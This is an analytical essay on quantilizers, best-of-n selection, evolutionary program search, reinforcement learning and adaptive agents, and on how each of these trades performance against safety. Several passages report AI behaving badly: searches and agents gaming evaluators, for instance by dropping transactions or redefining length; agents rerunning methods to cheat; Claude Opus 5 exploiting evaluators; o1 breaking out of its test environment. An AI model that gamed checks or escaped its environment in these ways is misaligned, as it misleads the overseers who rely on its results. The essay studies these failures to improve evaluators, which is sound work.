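*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing adds little to a generative model. A model that imitates a good human is very unlikely to either take over the world or solve quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the trusted distribution. Selection strong enough to produce the chemistry solution could also produce the takeover.

Picking the best of n draws can make any output, brilliant or disastrous, at most n times as likely, so 10,000 draws would almost never find a breakthrough with one chance in a billion per draw. The method works well when good results are much more common than disasters. If a breakthrough has one chance in 10,000 per draw and a disaster one in a billion, best-of-10,000 with a good filter finds the breakthrough 63 percent of the time, and the risk of disaster stays below one in 100,000. In a field with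 convex payoffs, the most valuable results may be as rare as the disasters, depending on the generator.

MIRI mentions Taylor's "targeted impact" proposal, which might ease this trade-off by requiring low impact only in a restricted domain. The post's author could not see how the resulting algorithm differed from ordinary quantilizing.

The post's other objection is that selection takes too much computation. Each doubling of the number of draws adds one bit of selection, so a thousand draws give about 10 bits and a million give about 20. The second ten bits therefore take about a thousand times as many draws as the first ten. The author concludes that a developer would probably do better to train a bigger model for longer. This objection is strong where a better model is available and just as trustworthy, but weaker where the larger model is harder to trust, because the computation spent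 on extra draws would then provide safety as well as performance.

One commenter replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that maximize without any trusted distribution, on tasks where the distribution is in fact safe and mild filtering is enough. They were never meant to make generative models safer. The same commenter suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs to avoid repeating the computation for every answer. According to Beirami and colleagues, Meta did something similar when it trained Llama 2 further on best-of-n outputs. A model trained this way needs only one draw per answer, but it may produce outputs that neither the generator nor the filter would have chosen, so the n-fold limit does not automatically apply to it. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant says that how to train a quantilizer is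 an open problem.

Soft optimization methods raise a score while limiting how strongly they optimize it. Some work on these methods answers the objection about power by tying the limit to the quality of the filter. In the calculation of the best q, halving the average hidden cost k doubles the selection that the guarantee supports when scores are exponential, and quadruples it with the convex payoff. A user who improves the filter can therefore select harder with the same assurance. But someone has to measure the improvement, and users will always be tempted to select a little harder than the measurement justifies.

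Another commenter suggests training the generator on its own outputs so that its typical outputs gradually improve. The post's author is only partly reassured, because a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous model. After each retraining, the n-fold limit is relative to the new generator rather than the one the user originally trusted.

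## Evolutionary search and repeated selection

The calculations so far mostly assume a fixed generator. In cumulative selection, the candidates selected in each round seed the next, so the proposal distribution moves towards what the filter selects for. A search can then reach results that no practical number of independent draws would find, but the guarantee that limited the risk of a single batch becomes much weaker.

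Suppose a searcher wants one particular string of 28 characters, each a capital letter or a space. There are 27^28 such strings, or about 10^40, so drawing them at random is hopeless. The biologist Richard Dawkins popularized an example of this kind to show what small steps can do. Start with a random string, make 100 copies, and change one randomly chosen character in each copy to a random one. Keep whichever string has the most correct characters, parent included, and copy that one in the next generation. If k characters are still wrong, the chance that at least one copy corrects one of them is

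1 − (1 − k/756)^100,

because the change has to land on one of the k wrong positions out of 28 and then draw the right character out of 27. The chance is 74 percent with ten characters wrong and 12 percent with one wrong. On average, the search takes about 47 generations, or 4,700 copies.

Repeated selection works because the filter scores partial success. If it scored only whether the whole string was right, every wrong string would get the same score, and the search would do no better than guessing. The lock that confirmed each digit separately helped the searcher in the same way. The search also needs a path of small improvements. If every small change to a fairly good program broke it, the search would get stuck at that program.

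### Ten rounds and the n-fold limit

One round of best-of-100 makes no output more than 100 times as likely as it is in a single draw. The limit is much higher when ten rounds follow one another and each round's 100 candidates are variations on the last winner. Selection can make each step up to 100 times as likely as it would be in a chain that makes one variation per round and passes it on, so it can make a particular sequence of ten steps up to 100^10, or 10^20, times as likely. The same limit applies to the final output, because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that end in it. A single batch of 1,000 has the same number of candidates, but its limit is 1,000.

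For example, suppose an output becomes disastrous only after ten successive unusual changes, each with a 1 percent chance given the ones before it. An unselected chain makes all ten with a probability of 1 in 10^20. If the filter happens to reward each change, at least one of the 100 candidates makes the change in a given round 63 percent of the time, and the search completes all ten about 1 percent of the time. Running 1,000 unselected chains and keeping the best result would produce the disastrous output with a probability of at most 1 in 10^17.

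The limit of 10^20 is only an upper bound. If the ten changes don't affect whether a candidate passes the filter, selection doesn't make them any more likely. But a limit that large rules out almost nothing, so a user can no longer rely on it for safety. The divergence grows more slowly because it adds up from round to round. It is at most 36 nats for the ten rounds, compared with 5.9 for the single batch.

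Doubling the number of rounds squares the limit, while running two searches in parallel and keeping the better result only doubles it. Milder selection in each round also lowers the limit. Ten rounds of best-of-2 have a limit of 1,024, about the same as a single best-of-1,000 batch.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Two systems from Google DeepMind apply cumulative selection to computer programs. Each has a store of programs, a language model that writes new versions of them (the generator), an automatic evaluator that runs and scores each version (the filter), and a rule for choosing which programs the model sees next.

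FunSearch, from 2023, worked on cap sets, which are sets of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four points, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions, there are 6,561 points to choose from, and a brute-force search for a 512-point cap set would face about 10^779 possibilities, according to *X-evolve* (2025).

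FunSearch has the language model write a priority function, a short program that assigns each point a number, rather than searching those possibilities directly. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) explains that a fixed program then adds points in order of priority, skips any that would break the rule, and returns the size of the finished set as the score. The resulting set is valid whatever numbers the function assigns. Programs that run quickly enough and without obvious errors go into the store.

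*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) reports that the search found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Mathematicians can check such a set without trusting the model that helped to find it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that the researchers learned from FunSearch's programs that its solutions had symmetries, and then restricted the search to sets with those symmetries. This led to the largest improvement in the cap set lower bound in 20 years.

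AlphaEvolve, from 2025, can evolve code in any programming language. A user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the store of programs. To keep the store varied, the system can divide it into islands that evolve separately, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. Otherwise, descendants of one early successful program could fill the store, and the candidates would share the same faults.

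*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. Anyone can verify the new method by working through the algebra. The system evolved a program that searches for such methods, and Google DeepMind (2025) says the changes to that program took 15 mutations. Asking the model for all of those changes at once would have been much less likely to succeed, for the same reason that a random string is unlikely to match the target.

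### Training the generator on its winners

A developer can get the same compounding by training a model on its own best outputs. Suppose the developer selects the best of 100 outputs for each of many prompts, and trains the model until a single draw has the same distribution as those winners. In the second round, each output is already equivalent to the best of 100, so the best of 100 new outputs is equivalent to the best of 10,000 draws from the original model. After ten rounds, a single draw is equivalent to the best of 10^20 draws from the original model, which is more than anyone could make directly. The developer reaches this point with only 100 draws per training example in each round.

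A filter's errors compound in the same way. With the earlier filter whose very highest scorers were worthless, one round of training on best-of-10 outputs would raise the average true value from 0.49 to 0.82, but a second round would return it to 0.49 and a third would reduce it to 0.09.

Real training only approximates this. A network learns from a limited sample of winners, so it may lose rare outputs, and it may carry a habit over to prompts where nobody selected for it. Training also has a more permanent effect than evolutionary search. A user who finds a bad program in the store can empty the store and start again with the same model. Training changes the model for every later use, and the developer can go back to an older copy only after noticing that something is wrong.

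### How much evolution adds to plain sampling

If independent sampling does nearly as well as evolutionary search, a user can keep the n-fold limit and lose little in quality. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two alternatives to evolution. The first draws programs independently and keeps the best. The second shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, so the score is used only in the final choice.

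The researchers compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second method did so on six. The researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of these results may be due to chance.

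Evolution may also be more useful with larger budgets. One of the nine problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. We can't tell how much of that lead comes from the search method, because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

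Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for machine-learning competitions, in only two of ten such competitions. The method that showed the model earlier programs did so in six. Seeing earlier programs seems to have helped in these competitions even without selection by score, so a user can get some of the benefit of repeated rounds without much of the optimization pressure.

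The way people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. On one problem from analysis, every method lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482 for the same $20. An expert's hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the same good circle packing in all three runs with them but in only one of three without them.

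A user with a fixed budget also has to choose between width, the number of independent runs, and depth, the number of iterations in each run. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. They then calculated how each method would have done with every smaller combination of width and depth.

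The best way to divide the budget between the number of runs and their length varied widely. On PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to language models, the EvoX method did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations at a tenth of the budget, while the OpenEvolve method did best with 36 runs of 22. The ranking of methods also changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, a task about planning low-cost data transfers, EvoX came last of the three methods with one run and first with 40. Most researchers report between one and three runs, so a published winner may not be the best choice for a user with a different budget.

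Counting iterations also hides differences in how much computation each one uses. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and part of the store, so it is much longer than a prompt that only describes the task. In a second study, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that each program from an evolutionary search used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as an independent sample. They repeated the comparison with equal token budgets and removed programs that had cheated. The table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best score from independent sampling, across the three methods.

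| Task | GPT-5 mini | A second model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution led by more than 5 percent on only one task, the Heilbronn problem, which is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. The researchers suggest that a good answer to this problem can be improved many times by editing, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good. That explanation is incomplete, because Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more than 50 percent from evolution on Cloudcast, where GPT-5 mini gained almost nothing. The researchers also had to end the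 comparison when they ran out of independent samples. Evolution was still improving then, so its lead might have grown.

A 5 percent lead can be very valuable if the payoff is convex, and may determine the entire payoff if only a new record is rewarded. Even so, these results are a good reason to try independent sampling first. It uses few resources, runs in parallel, and still has its n-fold limit.

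### Exploits that nobody had to intend

In the first of these studies, the highest-scoring program was useless because it left out almost all the work. In the transaction scheduling task, a program must order three workloads of 100 database transactions each so that each workload finishes as early as possible. The evaluator never checked whether a schedule contained all 100. The winning program, from a method called AdaEvolve, scheduled one transaction in each workload and dropped the other 99. It scored 21,277, over four times any previous result, while the best program that scheduled everything scored 4,386. Another method's winning program also dropped transactions, but this was harder to spot because it completed two workloads and left out about 45 transactions from the third.

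Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme version. A researcher who did only three runs would have had about a 15 percent chance of seeing it. More searching made the evaluator's gap more likely to determine the result, just as larger chemical libraries contained more docking artefacts.

Evolutionary search can find an exploit without any model planning it. A model that edits a long program will sometimes introduce a bug that drops a transaction. If one edit in 1,000 does this, a search of 8,000 edits will contain about eight such bugs, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 3,000. Fewer transactions finish sooner, so the faulty program gets a higher score and enters the store. The search then gives the model this program as an example of good work, and later edits that drop more transactions score higher still. In the worst transaction-scheduling run that Oved and colleagues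 examined in their token study, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit.

A generator that deliberately looked for gaps in the filter would presumably find them sooner. But an exploit in the final result is weak evidence that the generator was looking for one, because repeated selection can produce one from accidental variations.

Users of AlphaEvolve have had similar trouble. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) follows 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments over three months and describes exploits as a frequent failure. One program created its own type of list and redefined "length" for it. A user often found that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

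Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to test their defences by searching for prompts that get past a language model's safeguards. In early runs, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluator counted the missing response as a successful attack.

### Gains that held up on new tests

Repeated selection against a proxy can also produce real improvements. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour. An agent would propose a training method, train the model with it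 for about 30 minutes, and post its score and code for the others to build on. This made the search cumulative, though each attempt was far more elaborate than a single edit.

For all ten behaviours, the highest-scoring method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When a separate AI system held conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the corrected models did better in almost every comparison.

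The improvement probably generalized largely because of how the score was designed. The score was the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks, which is the n-th root of the product of n numbers. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 60 percent but its geometric mean is zero. An exploit therefore scores zero unless it works on every benchmark. When the agents optimized a single benchmark instead, the improvement did not generalize.

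Chen and colleagues also kept the hidden test data out of the agents' reach and had another model inspect the code before each training run. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and only one of those reached the top three on its leaderboard. In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Rerunning a method for this reason exploits the optimizer's curse and doesn't require a loophole in the benchmark.

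About three quarters of the methods trained the model partly on its own outputs. So such training can improve a model's behaviour when the selection is sound, at least over short runs.

Beating the original model is a modest standard, and the winning scores were biased upwards because each was the best of about 150. The models also became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's test for rejecting methods that damaged general ability used too few questions to detect losses of that size.

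### Repairing the evaluator

Testing the winner again on fresh data corrects for luck, as it does with drug hits. But if the user picks the winner by its result on the new test, that test becomes part of the filter and will overstate the winner's performance too. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they kept the provoking conversations as a final test and didn't use them to make any choices.

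Retesting on fresh data won't expose a program that exploits a gap in the test if the new test has the same gap. The transaction scheduling evaluator already used random workloads, and the researchers ran each winning program again to remove the effect of luck, but the program that dropped 99 transactions passed again. Counting the transactions in each schedule fixed the problem. In the token study, this reduced AdaEvolve's apparent advantage over independent sampling from 406 percent to 2 percent.

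More measurements help where noise is the main problem. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to design detectors for malicious requests. They believe that much of the early progress over about 2,500 designs came from random differences between training runs, so they trained each design several times before scoring it.

Gideoni and colleagues had the same problem with programs that combine several calls to a language model to answer questions from a mathematics competition. The programs that the searches selected scored more than 10 percentage points lower on a later year's questions than on the questions used to select them. A majority vote among the model's answers dropped by about 5 points. Measuring every program precisely would have been expensive, so the researchers remeasured only the top fifth. This way, independent sampling found a program that held up on the new questions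 and did about as well as a vote among ten answers.

Another approach is to design evaluators that give the search less to exploit. FunSearch's evaluator builds the cap set itself, so a priority function can produce a small set but not an invalid one. In the token study, the evaluators for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem checked every result in full, and the audit found no exploits in 120 runs on each problem.

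Few evaluators are that complete at first. AlphaEvolve's developers added a model that reviews each new experiment for known kinds of exploit, and a trial run that uses little compute before the full search. Bäuerle and colleagues found that exploits still appeared, and that users often started a search, watched what it exploited, and restarted it with a better evaluator. This suggests that people discover part of what they want only after seeing a search produce results they don't want.

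Developers can partly automate this work. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first moved each evaluator into a separate workspace that the agent under test could not modify. One model then looked for ways to pass without doing the task, another repaired the evaluator, and the cycle repeated. The researchers accepted a repair only if honest solutions still passed, because a repair could otherwise prevent exploits by making the evaluator reject everything.

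Before the repairs, Claude Opus 5 could exploit 295 of the tasks. Afterwards, it failed to exploit 201 of those in all three attempts. In a harder test on 102 command-line tasks, where it could read the evaluator's code, its rate of successful exploits fell from 99 percent to 63 percent. Honest success on those tasks fell only from 93 to 91 percent.

Three failed attempts to exploit an evaluator are weak evidence that it is safe to search against. If an exploit works one time in five, all three attempts would fail about half the time, and an evolutionary search may make 8,000 attempts. A search of that size needs either an evaluator that withstands thousands of attempts or a different kind of check on the winner that the search has never used for selection.

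## Where adaptive agents do better than sampling

Independent samples are generated without using the results of earlier ones. Evolutionary search uses the results of each round to generate the next, while an adaptive agent can decide after every result what to try next, which tool to use, and whether to change its whole approach. The value of that freedom depends on how informative each result is and how long it takes to arrive.

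### Testing all at once or in turn

*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) models this choice for product designers. A designer has a list of candidates, one of which is right, and some idea of how likely each is to be right. Each test costs c and shows for certain whether that candidate is right. The designer can test several candidates in one batch but has to wait for the results, and each wait costs d. As with Nelson's fighter prototypes, one large batch takes less time but more tests than testing the candidates one at a time.

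The cheapest plan starts with the likeliest candidates and works down the list in batches. With N candidates, the best number of batches is about

√(2cN/d + ¼) − ½,

and at least one. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates, a test costs $1,000, and each wait costs $10,000. The formula gives four batches, and the best sizes are 40, 30, 20 and 10. The early batches are the largest because finding the answer early saves all the later waits.

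| Plan | Average tests | Average waits | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 100 | 1 | $110,000 |
| Four batches | 65 | 2 | $85,000 |
| One at a time | 50.5 | 50.5 | $555,500 |

If each wait cost $100,000 or more, a single batch would be cheapest. Testing strictly one at a time is worthwhile only when a test costs far more than a wait.

Loch and colleagues use the model to explain changes in two industries. Drug companies used to test five or ten compounds per round and moved to hundreds or thousands when automation made each test cheap. In car design, computer simulation made tests faster as well as cheaper, which favours many quick rounds. The effect of noisy tests is less clear. Noise makes parallel testing less attractive according to the published abstract, but more attractive according to a 1999 draft of the paper, which reasoned that designers learn less between rounds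 when results are noisy.

### What feedback can save

In that model, a failed test rules out only one candidate, so testing candidates one at a time saves at most about half of the tests. Feedback saves far more tests when one result gives information about many candidates.

Suppose one of 1,048,576 changes to a program introduced a bug, and running any past version shows whether the bug was there yet. A programmer who tests the middle version learns which half of the history contains the faulty change, and can then test the middle of that half, and so on. Since 1,048,576 is 2^20, twenty tests are enough. A programmer who had to choose every test in advance would need to run all 1,048,575 versions between the original and the latest to be sure of finding the faulty change, because skipping a version would make it impossible to distinguish the change just before it from the one just after.

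There are also plans between these extremes. The last column of the table assumes that each wait costs as much as ten tests.

| Rounds | Tests | Total cost, in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,585 |
| 2 | 2,046 | 2,066 |
| 4 | 124 | 164 |
| 7 | 44 | 114 |
| 20 | 20 | 220 |

Pausing once to look at the results cuts the number of tests by a factor of about 500, and the cheapest plan overall has seven rounds. So a search can get most of the benefit of adaptivity from a few large batches, with a person deciding what to test next after each batch.

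Better tests, such as those that check each part separately, account for some savings that seem to come from adaptivity. The earlier lock that confirmed each digit separately took at most 120 guesses, and twelve people could split those guesses, one digit each, without communicating. Parallel search can therefore keep this saving.

### Why users may prefer agents

The writer Gwern Branwen makes a much broader case for adaptivity in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In his terms, a tool AI only computes answers, as a route planner does, and leaves people to act on them, while an agent AI acts on its own. He expects users to prefer agents for economic and technical reasons.

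Agents have an economic advantage because human oversight slows a process down. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program takes over each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed. The overseer may also make the results worse. In chess played by teams of people and computers, people at first improved on the computer's choices, but from about 2007 teams increasingly lost through human mistakes. Users also want the outcome more than advice about it, as when someone who asks for directions would usually rather be at the destination.

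Choosing what to do next improves a system's thinking as well as its actions. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. During training, it can choose which examples to learn from. On one simple learning task, reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples, but only on the order of log(1/ε) well-chosen ones. Random trials may also contain no successes to learn from. Gripping an object takes a long sequence of precise movements, so a robot arm that moved at random might never manage it, whereas an agent can repeat its closest attempt and improve on it.

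Gwern adds a short proof that agents are never worse than tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. He notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares only how well the best agent and the best tool could perform. It doesn't account for the harm a mistaken action can do, and a user who cares about that has to trust the agent to hold back when it should.

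### Adaptivity without an unbounded goal

Most of this evidence shows that adaptivity is valuable, not that unbounded goals are. An adaptive medical trial, for example, is designed to stop early if the result is already clear. Similarly, the networks that adjust how long they compute would run for as long as possible on every problem if their designers rewarded only accuracy, so the designers penalize each step. Gwern says the right penalty depends on the price of computing and the value of the results. A buyer of random draws uses the same reasoning to decide when to stop.

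One of his examples is harder to explain this way. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one trained on the longer-term effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said the new system could lead users "toward a different state". YouTube earns money from viewing, so more viewing is presumably always better for it. When the owner's aim is open-ended, the simplest way to train a system is to reward it for as much as it can get, and a bounded target takes extra work to design.

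Others argue that capable agents will not stay bounded even if their tasks are. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool AI for the best way to use all the resources they control, the best plan may well use the AI as an agent, since the AI is one of those resources.

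These are serious reasons to doubt that a limited task guarantees limited behaviour. But they describe a side effect of training and competence, which buyers might pay to avoid. The claim that convex payoffs reward unbounded goals still needs evidence that buyers pay more for an agent that would never stop.

### Sampling against reinforcement learning

Language models allow a more direct comparison. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a developer has a model attempt many problems, checks the answers automatically, and adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. This is one way to train a generator on its winners. The alternative is to sample repeatedly from the original model and use the checker as the filter.

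In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts, one original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the Minerva problem set than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the success rate of single attempts from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts kept falling.

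For example, suppose the original model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and a second problem 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent. With seven or more attempts per problem, however, the original model has the higher average. With 256 attempts, it almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only the first.

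Researchers disagree about how much of the original models' lead comes from lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and on that measure training helped at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by hand. On the hardest GSM8K word problems that the models solved, the original model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same crossover in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. So guessing probably explains part of the lead in mathematics but not the whole pattern.

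Later studies explain what models lose in training. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared successes problem by problem and found that training made existing successes more reliable, but the models lost access to other correct solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses should fall mainly on problems the original model rarely solves, because training can commit the model to a wrong approach before it finds a correct answer. Yue and colleagues used eight attempts per problem in their own training runs. If a model solves a problem 1 time in 100, all eight attempts will fail 92 percent of the time.

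Training can also let a model solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small improvements at each step compound over a long chain of reasoning. If a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70 percent of the time, it completes the proof about once in 1,250 attempts. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds 36 percent of the time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solvable. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised coverage on difficult benchmarks above the original model's.

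Help from a stronger model seems to avoid the trade-off. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning had higher coverage than the original model throughout. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher model helped with examples near or beyond the limit of the original model's ability. This raised the success rate with both one attempt and 256.

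A user with an excellent checker and a large budget may therefore do as well by sampling from the original model as by training it further, at least on problems that the original sometimes solves. Without such a checker, the trained model is the better choice, because a correct answer among 256 samples is of little use to someone who can't identify it. Neither method needs an unbounded goal, since the reward for each problem has a maximum, which the model reaches by solving it.

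### Agents with a budget and a proof checker

Agents and sampling can also be combined. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI agents on 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he considered difficult and interesting enough that a solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. An agent had to prove or disprove each conjecture in the formal language Lean, and a separate program checked the proof.

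Each attempt was long and adaptive. The agent could write and run code, search 476,000 mathematics papers stored offline, and delegate work to subagents. It stopped when it had solved the problem, spent $300, or worked for 72 hours, and a tool showed how much of its budget was left. It had no internet access, and the checker ran in a separate container that the agent couldn't alter.

In the official run, each of five models made one attempt at each conjecture. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, including failed attempts. The researchers had counted the model's usage at about half its actual price, so its attempts could cost well over $300. They therefore excluded a third solution, which cost $405, from the official score.

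They also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets or different settings. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

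Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost of all attempts at over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. The extra spending on repeated attempts did produce more solutions. If the success rates in the table are typical, one attempt each at problems 548 and 571 had only a one in nine chance of solving both. But another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed, so the average success rate on those was probably below 2 percent.

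The runs show that a bounded agent, with a clear finishing point and a fixed budget for each attempt, can produce results in the upper tail. We don't know how much adaptivity contributed, because nobody spent the same money on single-shot proofs for comparison. Single-shot sampling probably would not have done as well, since the successful attempts took 5 to 84 hours of work.

The checker should almost never accept a false proof, but it also rejects a correct argument that the agent hasn't managed to write in Lean. According to Epoch AI, an AI-generated solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library lacked. Agents may therefore have found correct arguments that they got no credit for.

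These scores also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs.

### When sampling is enough

Sampling can replace an adaptive agent when good candidates aren't too rare, each attempt takes few resources, the user has a fast test they can trust, failures do no harm, and no opponent is reacting to what the searcher does. The table applies these conditions to four activities.

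| Activity | Cheap attempts | Fast, trustworthy test | Harmless failures | No reacting opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound screening | Yes | Fast, but only a proxy | Yes | Yes |
| Theorem proving | Usually | Yes, for formal proofs | Yes | Yes |
| Live trading | Only on past prices | No | No | No |
| Running a company | No | No | No | No |

Compound screening meets most of the conditions at the start of a project. Later, each test is a clinical trial, which is expensive, and a failure can hurt patients. A company then needs people or systems that learn from each result, as the maraviroc chemists did.

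Theorem proving comes closest to meeting all four. A failed proof harms nobody, and a theorem doesn't become harder because someone has tried to prove it. Sampling is limited here by how rarely it succeeds on hard problems, so bounded agents with a checker are a better choice than single guesses.

A trading firm can sample thousands of strategies and test them on past prices for very little money, but the optimizer's curse applies here too. If the firm tests 1,000 worthless strategies whose yearly results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the best one will show a profit of about 32 percent. Testing with real money is more reliable, but failures then cost money, and other traders respond by copying a strategy or trading against it. The firm therefore needs a program that adapts quickly, though it can still limit what the program may buy, how much it may lose, and when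 it must stop. These limits have to work automatically, because Gwern suggests that trading firms can't afford enough human oversight to catch errors in time, such as the faulty program that caused heavy losses at Knight Capital.

Running a company meets none of the conditions. A strategy may take years to show results, a bad one can ruin the company, competitors respond, and nobody can rerun the same year. Someone has to adapt as events unfold. Sampling is still useful for parts of the work, such as comparing advertisements or generating product designs. Investors can also sample by backing many companies and expecting most to fail.

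### When rivals buy more draws

Even where sampling works well, competition can push it to extremes. Suppose two firms draw candidates from the same generator, and the firm with the best candidate wins a prize V. Every draw is equally likely to be the best, so a firm that makes n draws against a rival's m wins with probability

n / (n + m).

If two firms compete for a prize worth V and each draw costs c, neither can gain by changing its number of draws when both make V/(4c). With a prize of $1 million and draws at $10 each, that is 25,000 draws per firm. A firm with no rivals would win the same prize with one draw. With ten firms, each would make 9,000 draws, and together they would spend $900,000 to win $1 million.

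Each draw can come from a worker that makes one attempt and stops. The pressure to maximize comes from the firms that decide how many attempts to buy. If the two firms agreed to halve their draws, each would keep the same chance of winning and save $125,000, but each could then gain by secretly buying about 10,000 more draws.

This is more dangerous when customers choose by the proxy score. With the earlier filter, whose very highest scorers were worthless, a firm that stopped at ten draws would have a product with an average true value of 0.82, close to the best possible with that filter. Against a rival with 25,000 draws, it would win about once in 2,500 contests. If both firms made 25,000 draws, the winning product would have an average true value of about 0.002. Each firm might know exactly where overoptimization begins and still have to go past it to win customers. The remedy is for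 customers to test the true value themselves, because then the firm that stopped at ten draws would win.

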